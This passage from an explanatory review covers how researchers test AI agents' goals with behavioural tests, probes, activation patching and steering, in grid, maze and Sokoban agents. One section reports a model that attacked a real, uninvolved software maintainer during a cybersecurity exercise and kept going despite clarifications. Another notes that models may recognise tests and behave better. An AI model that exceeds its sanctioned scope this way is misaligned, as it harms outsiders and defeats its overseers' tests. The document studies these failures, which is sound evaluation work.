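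The researchers then tested four irrelevant changes, none of which alters the length of the shortest path. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90°, transposed it (turning rows into columns), or swapped the start and the goal. No change made a statistically significant difference to the agent's success rate or the quality of its moves, and the researchers conclude that the agent was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

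However, this comparison can miss a directional bias. Suppose the agent did better whenever the goal lay to its right. If the original grids already varied randomly in orientation, reflecting them would help in some and hurt in others, and average performance would hardly change. Detecting the bias would require comparing performance by the direction of the goal, or checking how much it differed between each grid and its reflection.

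### The useless key

Arghal and colleagues also added keys to some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

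They suggest that the instruction was competing with an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. If so, the agent had a weak second goal, a little like the reinforcement-learning agent that hoarded keys instead of opening chests. Several details make the evidence less clear:

- The prompt explained how keys and doors work, and told the agent to fetch the key first if a door blocked its path. The agent may have misapplied this instruction, which would be a mistake of skill.
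- In open space, every step leads either towards the key or away from it, so about half of all stray moves would lead towards it by chance. The 75% should be compared with something like 50%, not with zero.
- Only about 3% of the agent's moves were non-optimal in the first place.

In another test, the grid had two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Since collecting it added no steps, this could be a harmless way of breaking a tie. The study also doesn't report how often the agent took the same path in matching grids without a key, so some of the preference may have been for the path itself. Testing the agent with a prompt that never mentions keys would show how much of the preference came from the instructions.

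### Reading the agent's map

To judge the agent's mistakes by its own picture of the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small models that extract information from activations. They recorded the agent's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. A probe received these activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produced a map.

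The maps were rough. A probe with one hidden layer identified about 70% of squares correctly, while a linear probe identified only 39% on 11 × 11 grids. The better probe nearly always marked the squares that held the agent and the goal, but it also marked their neighbours. Its best single guess for each was, on average, less than two steps from the correct square. It was much worse at locating walls.

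The researchers then placed the agent and the goal on their most probable squares in each decoded map, computed the best moves, and compared them with the agent's actual moves. The last column of the table gives the recovery rate, the percentage of moves suboptimal on the real map that were optimal on the decoded map.

| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Recovery rate |
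|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |
| Average | 86.9 | 82.5 | 57.9 |

On average, 57.9% of the agent's apparent mistakes were sensible moves on the map that the probe recovered. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of its failures came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Behaviour alone often can't distinguish these two causes, as in Bellot and colleagues' example of the medical AI with unknown beliefs.

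But the probe also makes mistakes. Suppose the goal is three squares to the agent's right, and the agent moves up. If the probe's map places the goal one row too high, moving up becomes optimal and the agent's mistake counts as recovered. The agent may have misplaced the goal, or it may have known where the goal was and moved up for some other reason, and the probe misread it. The probe is often off by a square or two, so the second possibility is serious.

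Some recoveries would also happen by chance. When the goal lies diagonally across open space, two of the four moves are optimal, so many wrong moves would look optimal even on an unrelated map. In dense mazes, where usually only one move is optimal, the recovery rate was 37.4%, compared with 88.4% in the sparsest grids that had walls. It would help to know the rate for maps randomly shifted by a square or two.

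Another problem is that the true grid explains more of the agent's moves overall than the decoded map does (86.9% versus 82.5%). If the map accurately recorded what the agent was acting on, we would expect the reverse. The researchers point out that choosing a single square for the agent and for the goal discards the map's uncertainty. When they considered the 3, 5 or 10 most probable positions instead, the maps explained more of the moves than the true grid did. But considering more positions can make more moves count as optimal, whatever the agent believes, so this result needs a comparison with random moves too.

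### Does the agent use the map?

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Arghal and colleagues therefore used activation patching to test whether the agent's moves depended on the activations. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both. They kept only the pairs in which the agent chose correctly both times, then patched the network by replacing some of its activations on one grid with those from the other.

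GPT-OSS-20B processes text in a series of layers. When the researchers patched a single early, middle or late layer, the agent's move did not change in any of 456 runs. They patched at several places in the text, including the point where the researchers had used probes to read the maps. The move changed only when they patched all layers at once. In 144 control runs where both grids called for the same move, patching left it unchanged, so the procedure did not simply disrupt the agent.

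Replacing every layer's activations for the grid's symbols is almost the same as showing the agent the other grid. It confirms that the agent responds to the grid, which its behaviour had already shown, but not that it relies on the map the probe found. Narrower patches may have failed because the agent can look back at the text of the grid while it reasons. By contrast, altering a few activations was enough to redirect a network trained to find cheese in mazes.

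The recovery rate is also harder to interpret because it uses maps from before the agent's reasoning, while the agent moves after it. The map's accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after. A different probe, which tried to predict the agent's next ten moves at once, got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The agent therefore seems to represent something about its route several steps ahead, though the probe could seldom read the full route.

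The study gives a good reason not to treat every wrong turn as evidence about the agent's goal, but the 57.9% figure is much less reliable as a measure of how many wrong turns came from false beliefs.

### Occasional slips by capable models

GPT-OSS-20B is a fairly small model, but much stronger ones also make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts came in families of four closely related versions.

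The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and a family of related versions, these five models' average dropped to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between getting a family right at least once and getting it right consistently ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

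The best models seem to make occasional errors across many easy questions, not just to fail consistently on a few. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. If it instead always failed the same 3% of families and never failed the others, its consistent score would stay at 97%. The observed 85.8% is much closer to the first figure.

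Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text and symbols. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a separate benchmark of visual tasks, attributes only 5% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to faulty reasoning. It attributes 53% to misperceiving what is in the image and 41% to misjudging what the image only implies, such as hidden objects or earlier events.

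A model that miscounts the mugs in an image gives little reason to suspect it has the wrong goal, but the same kind of error could look like a choice when an agent that operates a computer through screenshots deletes the wrong file. Repeating the test helps, because a different goal should lead to errors in a consistent direction, while random slips should not. Some perception errors also recur, so the tester should show the agent the same screenshot and ask it only to identify the right file. If it can do this reliably but still deletes the other file, misreading the screen is no longer a good explanation.

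### A change that should have mattered

An agent can also fail a test by carrying on when it should have changed course, like the robot arms that reached for objects that were no longer there. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, studied such a case after an incident in July 2026, when it was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on simulated targets. AISI (2026) reports that the model also tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise, and that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

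In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as a fictional part of the exercise. This suggests an innocent explanation, that the model meant no harm to outsiders but didn't realize the maintainer was one. If so, it should stop once it learns that the maintainer is real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in simulation. During long tasks, software periodically condenses an agent's earlier work into a summary, from which the agent continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the key step, removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue while another system simulated the results of its actions.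 Separately, they asked the model whether continuing was within the scope of the exercise and whether it would harm a real person.

After about four clarifications, on average, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

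Mythos 5 usually obeyed the limit when the summary stated it as a direct prohibition, so it evidently could find information in the summary and act on it. We therefore can't explain the earlier result by saying that it overlooked the summary altogether. When the summary gave only the facts that implied the limit, Mythos 5 either didn't infer the limit or inferred it and didn't act on it.

### Rival readings of the replays

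Asking a model directly about an action works like Everitt and colleagues' component tests. Mythos 5 could judge the action correctly when that was its only task, so a lack of understanding is an unlikely cause. But a direct question also draws attention to the issue. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In the other runs, the model may never have considered it.

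The wording of the question also matters. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three of them.

Järviniemi and colleagues favour motivated reasoning as the explanation, meaning that the model's conclusions depend partly on whether they would allow it to finish the task. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 took signs that an AI coding assistant was in use as evidence that the maintainer was itself an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 also used these arguments more than Anthropic's less capable models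 did, which counts against a general lack of reasoning ability as the explanation.

If these errors were random, some should have pointed the other way. But a model that reached a false conclusion for any reason would probably defend it with one-sided arguments, so the pattern doesn't prove that a wish to finish the task produced the conclusion. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks even when the reasoning was poor, but they call their evidence indirect because they lack details of the training.

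If they are right, Mythos 5 was pursuing the task it had been given rather than an entirely foreign goal, but without a limit that its designers wanted and that it could state when asked. A decoupling test could check this by giving the model an equally easy, legitimate way to finish. If the model took that route and left the maintainer alone, the attack was only a means of finishing the task.

### When the agent recognises a test

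The replays were simulated, and a model that suspected this might have attacked because it expected no one to get hurt. The test would then overstate the danger in real use. A model might also suspect that someone is testing its conduct and behave better than it otherwise would, in which case the test would understate the danger.

Järviniemi and colleagues examined the reasoning of eight models in 100 more simulated scenarios to see how common each suspicion was. The table shows how often each model reached the final stage of an attack on an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

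| Model | Runs that reached the final stage | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
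| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a perfect record, but GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be too difficult, so it might do worse in a scenario where attacking was easier. A missing skill can therefore make an agent look either well behaved or misguided.

GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left the model out of their main analysis of the replays, and its 32% is hard to interpret. The other models described the online services they were using as real more often than as simulated. The researchers don't think such suspicions undermine their main findings about Mythos 5.

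Suspicion of a conduct test makes the newer Anthropic models' results harder to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, but its successors did so far more often. The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 could therefore mean that Anthropic improved the models' aims, or that the models got better at recognising tests. The researchers say they can't tell which.

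Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discounting bad behaviour just because the model remarks that it is in a simulation, since models also say this in real use. They cite OpenAI's finding that such remarks appeared in 0.76% of one model's internal traffic. In the original incident, the model's remark about being in a simulation was false.

But the source of the false belief matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. In those cases, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An agent with the intended goal could easily have started such an attack, so starting one is weaker evidence about the agent's goal than continuing one after 16 corrections.

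Most of this evidence is text the models wrote, either as reasoning or in reply to questions. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify it. A model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its action, and an answer about harm may reflect what the model was trained to say.

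## Finding goal representations inside a network

A tester can examine an agent's activations instead of relying on what it writes. Suppose the company trains a probe that can read the parcel's position from its courier robot's activations. This doesn't show that the parcel is the robot's goal, because the robot may register the parcel only as an obstacle, or its network may contain the information without using it. The tester would get better evidence by changing the position represented in the network and seeing whether the robot drives to the new place.

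*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes probing and steering as separate problems. Probing tests whether a policy's activations contain enough information to predict what an action will do, while steering tests whether changing those activations changes the outcome in the intended direction.

Researchers can sometimes read information from an agent's activations without being able to show that the agent uses it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers trained a small model to read from a language model's activations how firmly it was committed to its next action. The readings had a rank correlation of 0.771 with the true values, compared with 0.644 for a baseline that used only length. The researchers then tried to steer the agent by adding an activation pattern associated with a particular action. The agent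 switched to that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random pattern of the same size. This experiment didn't show that the agent used the information, but it didn't rule that out either, because the researchers altered only certain layers and had no pattern known to work on this model for comparison.

### Cheese or corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues gave an early demonstration that both steps can succeed for a goal. They studied Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking agents, mainly one trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares of each maze.

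They first studied the agent's behaviour. When the cheese is away from the corner, the routes to the two usually share a first stretch and then divide at what they call a decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 with a decision square and with the cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. In most of the others it headed for the corner, although in some it reached neither.

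A tester who always guessed "cheese" would therefore be right 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues did better with a simple statistical rule based on three distances:

- from the cheese to the top right corner, in a straight line
- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps through the maze
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line

The agent was less likely to go to the cheese when any of these features was larger. On held-out mazes, the rule correctly predicted whether the agent would go to the cheese 82.4% of the time. Always guessing that it would go to the cheese is right 71.4% of the time, so the rule removes more than a third of the wrong guesses. If the agent had gone to the cheese at random in 71.4% of mazes, no feature of the maze could have improved on the constant guess. The improvement suggests that the agent has at least two goals, and that the layout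 of the maze affects which one it pursues.

This makes a single test misleading. Moving the cheese to the other side of a wall barely changes the picture but can add many steps to the route. In one pair of mazes, the straight-line distances were the same, but the route to the cheese was longer in the second maze, and the agent was much less likely to take it. A tester might conclude from the first maze alone that the agent had learned the intended goal, or from the second alone that it had learned to go to the corner.

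One fixed set of values seems to explain only part of the behaviour. Like the agent in Amin and Singh's example that finds two squares rewarding, the agent might value both the cheese and the corner, and value each less the longer it takes to reach. But then only the number of steps should affect its choice, since it can't move through walls. Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese also affected its behaviour, even after they accounted for steps. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it.

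There is little evidence that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the agent's choice to go to it. Removing the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese from the rule lowered its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Among 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, this distance had no effect in three, and in one the agent was slightly more likely to go to the cheese when this distance was greater. In all 13, the agent was less likely to go to the cheese when either of the other two distances was greater, which is good evidence that its choice depends on context.

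Lack of skill could also explain part of the pattern. A long route may be harder for the network to work out, so the agent might sometimes head for the corner because it can't find the way to the cheese. The behavioural results alone don't rule this out.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The network processes an image of the maze in a series of layers. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these maps while moving the cheese, and picked out eleven channels whose high values moved with it.

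A channel that follows the cheese makes the cheese's position readable. To test whether the agent uses it, they applied a form of activation patching that they call resampling:

1. Run the network on maze A and note its most probable move at the decision square.
2. Run it on maze B, which has different walls, and record the eleven channels.
3. Run it on maze A again, but replace the eleven channels with those from maze B.
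4. Check whether the most probable move has changed.

If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the positions differ, the agent should act as though the cheese were where it is in maze B. Across 200 mazes, the most probable move changed in 40% of cases when the positions differed and in 11% when they were the same.

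The difference between the 40% and the 11% matters more than the 40% itself, because replacing activations can disrupt a network whatever they represent. The 11% gives an idea of how much disruption to expect, and it also shows that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position. We shouldn't expect the 40% to be close to 100%, because the same move will often lead toward both the old and new positions, and because this agent often ignores the cheese.

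A second measurement gives weaker support. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes and added a control with eleven other randomly chosen channels.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

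As expected, the cheese's position made a difference only for the channels that track it. But 0.88 is 70% of 1.26, so on this measure most of the effect did not depend on the cheese's position. The researchers acknowledge that the dependence on position is weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only that information.

### Redirecting the agent

Mini and colleagues tested whether high values in these channels could draw the agent to a place they chose. They picked a position in channel 55 and set the activation there to a high value, changing just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

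To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated how probable the agent was to walk straight to each square. If the shortest path to a square has n steps and the agent takes each correct step with probability π₁, π₂ and so on, the score is

(π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ)^(1/n)

which is an average probability per step. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the mean score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. The difference is larger than it looks. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means a 1.3% chance of walking to the square without a single wrong step, and 0.695 means 2.6%.

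This is better evidence of a goal than a probe could give. Information about a wall also affects an agent's moves, but marking a place as a wall would not attract the agent to it. Here the agent navigated the maze to the marked place, as we would expect if the channels give the rest of the network the location of something worth reaching. This result also weakens the suggestion that the agent misses the cheese only because it lacks skill, since it could reach many other squares when the researchers marked them.

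### What partial control leaves unexplained

The edits worked less well the further the chosen square was from the agent's usual route to the corner. Real cheese placed at a square attracted the agent more strongly than any edit did, so the network must have other ways of registering cheese that Mini and colleagues did not find.

The channels also don't explain how the network chooses between the cheese and the corner. They seem to represent where the cheese is, which is closer to a belief than to a desire. Editing them changes where the agent acts as if the cheese is, but not how heavily it weighs cheese against the corner. Similarly, if the company made its robot register the parcel in the wrong room and the robot drove there, the company would learn that the robot goes to parcels, but not when it would prefer a blue door to a parcel.

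Another experiment supports this reading. The researchers recorded the network's activations for a maze with cheese, subtracted those for the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the activations as the agent ran made it much less likely to go to the cheese. In most of the mazes they examined, this had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. A general desire for cheese should not depend on the cheese's position, so the subtraction probably removed the information that cheese was there.

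Subtracting the cheese vector weakened the agent's pull toward the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The researchers also built a vector for the top right corner. Adding that vector drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. If each vector controlled the strength of a goal, we would expect it to work in both directions. The researchers could weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen the pull of the corner, even at the same time, but they had not found the mechanism that weighs the two.

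### Plans in a box-pushing game

Later work has revealed more about how a trained agent decides where to go. Most of it uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agents use a network called DRC, which processes the board several times before each move. Their designers gave them no planning procedure, but they solve more levels when made to wait a few steps before moving, so they may be using the extra steps to plan.

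Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such an agent plans. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the agent's activations than with the picture of the board alone. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps. In some levels, the agent first formed a route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

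They then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates, in percent, for these edits and for random patterns of the same size in each of the network's three layers.

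| Layer | Agent's route: probe pattern | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random patterns often sent the agent the long way too, probably because disrupting the short route leaves only one alternative. The 56.2% in the first layer is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but the results in the third layer are hard to explain unless the agent uses the plan.

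In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without a probe. In their DRC network, some channels each represent a direction, and a high value at a square means that the agent intends to push a box that way from there. The network extends these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

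Researchers classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as carrying the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared their channels with probes of the kind that Bush and colleagues and *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had used. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its next move to a chosen alternative in 53.2% of cases, while editing through a probe did so in 20.7%. For the movement of boxes, the figures were much closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%. They explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Because a probe is trained only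 to predict, it can rely on anything that correlates with the plan, just as the driving network relied on the brake light.

### Testing what the planner prefers

Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of how the network plans to make an unusual prediction. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step in Sokoban, so it should prefer short paths, and it usually takes them. But they found nothing in the plan that represented its length. The network seemed to choose whichever path was complete first, which is normally the shortest because paths grow one square at a time.

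"Take the shortest path" and "take the first path to be completed" therefore coincide in ordinary play, much like a goal and its proxy. To separate them, the researchers edited the network's starting activations in a level with two paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When they drew in all but two squares of each path, the agent chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long path and two from the short one, it chose the short one. This decoupling test inside the network used a single level and a starting state that would not occur naturally, but it confirmed a preference the researchers had worked out from the mechanism and that few people would have guessed from watching the agent play.

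Internal evidence can also identify a missing skill. The agent, trained on 10 × 10 boards, could solve a certain zigzag level up to 15 × 15 but no larger. A tester watching only its behaviour could not tell why it stopped pushing boxes to targets. Inside the network, the plan still started from the boxes and targets, but its activations faded before the two ends met. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the agent solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, though larger factors could make the plan unstable. Since the change only made the plan last longer, the original failure was almost certainly one of capability.

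Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is an example of what Hubinger and colleagues warned about, a learned system that searches internally for plans that serve its own objective. Their evidence for the search is strong, and they found the same main structures in four more networks trained from different random seeds. They have less evidence about the objective. Apart from the preference between paths, they did not distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, and the targets were always where the boxes were supposed to go.

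Even in this network, moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes makes it choose a different and worse plan. The researchers don't know why. They found nothing inside the network that suggests a second goal, though a tester who saw only the agent's behavior might suspect one.

### Predicting a failure before testing it

A correct interpretation of an agent's internals should predict failures that nobody has yet seen. The clearest example so far comes from the Pong agents. Delfosse and colleagues inferred from a decision tree that their agent followed the opponent's paddle, and when they hid the opponent, the agent's score collapsed. However, they had derived the tree from a small neural network they trained, and such a tree can differ from the network it imitates.

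*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree directly, so that the rules people read are the rules the agent follows. One SYMPOL agent consistently solved a small grid game in which it had to reach a goal square without touching lava, but the researchers saw from its tree that it had not learned the actual task. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had predicted. They then retrained it with both in random positions.

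An agent that gets stuck is not competently pursuing any goal, so what the researchers present as goal misgeneralization looks more like a capability failure under both definitions from 2022, and perhaps a memorised route. Their reading was still useful because it correctly predicted that a trivial change would break the policy, but it doesn't identify a wrong goal.

Attempts to predict fragility from ordinary deep networks are older but less precise. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) mapped which parts of the screen influenced a strong Pong agent. While the agent was lining up a winning shot, its own paddle influenced it, but the ball and the rest of the screen had almost no effect. The researchers inferred that the agent had overfitted to its particular opponent, which they could not have learned from watching it win. But similar maps did not reveal the weakness that Delfosse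 and colleagues found in other Pong agents, so a normal-looking map shouldn't reassure a tester.

### The objection that goals can't be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no method of this kind can measure goal-directedness objectively. They make separate arguments about behaviour and internals.

They argue that measures based on behaviour presuppose a formal description of goals and agents, and that the result depends on that description. They discuss a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, in which an agent is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it is optimising for the goal predicts its behaviour. If a mouse wanders through a maze that contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering is indistinguishable from optimal pursuit. Patching the definition can exclude this case,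 but then the answer depends on the patch. If a second mouse is competing for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

A goal can also be described in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat now or keep the cheese for later. One can add another condition to any description, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to decide which description is right.

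Looking inside the agent doesn't settle the matter, in their view, because a probe assumes that internal states have a certain meaning. Different networks, or different parts of one network, can implement the same goal in different ways, so a probe that detects it in one may miss it in another. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. A mouse whose brain represents only "something yellow" still reliably pursues cheese if cheese is the only yellow thing around.

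To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two simple tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the maze and Sokoban studies, because the classifiers had only raw weights and no information about what the networks did with any input. Those studies looked for a representation in the activations of a particular network and then altered it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure could be due to the classifiers, though they think the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly.

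### How far intervention answers the objection

The best reply is that researchers can use interventions to make predictions that can fail. They can predict that raising an activation at a certain square will bring the agent there without settling what it means to want cheese. In the maze, this prediction was often right. In the language-model study, targeted steering did no better than random steering, even though the probe had worked. If researchers were only reading their own assumptions into a network, the results should not differ this much.

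Different networks can realise the same goal in different ways. This matters much less for judging one agent than for building a universal goal detector, because a tester can look for the representation in that agent and test it there. The tester would still have to start again with an agent built differently, since the Sokoban results cover several training runs but mainly one type of network.

Successful prediction also answers part of the complaint about formalism. Brown and Young assumed that each object has a single value for an agent. This assumption could have been false, but it predicted their agents' preferences well. If another formalism predicted the choices equally well, the tester could use either. The tester could then no longer claim to have found the agent's one true goal, but Orseau and colleagues had already presented agency as relative to the observer's assumptions. Rajcic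 and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state those assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

The reply is weakest on how specifically to describe a goal. Mini and colleagues say that eleven channels track the cheese, but these channels might respond to any small yellow object, and editing them would redirect the agent the same way in either case. A tester could check by putting a yellow gem in the maze and observing both the channels and the agent's route. Each such test can rule out a description, but others will always fit every maze tried so far. The internal evidence therefore supports claims such as "in mazes like these, the agent goes to what these channels mark", and the tester still needs decoupling tests to find out what the channels will mark in a new environment.
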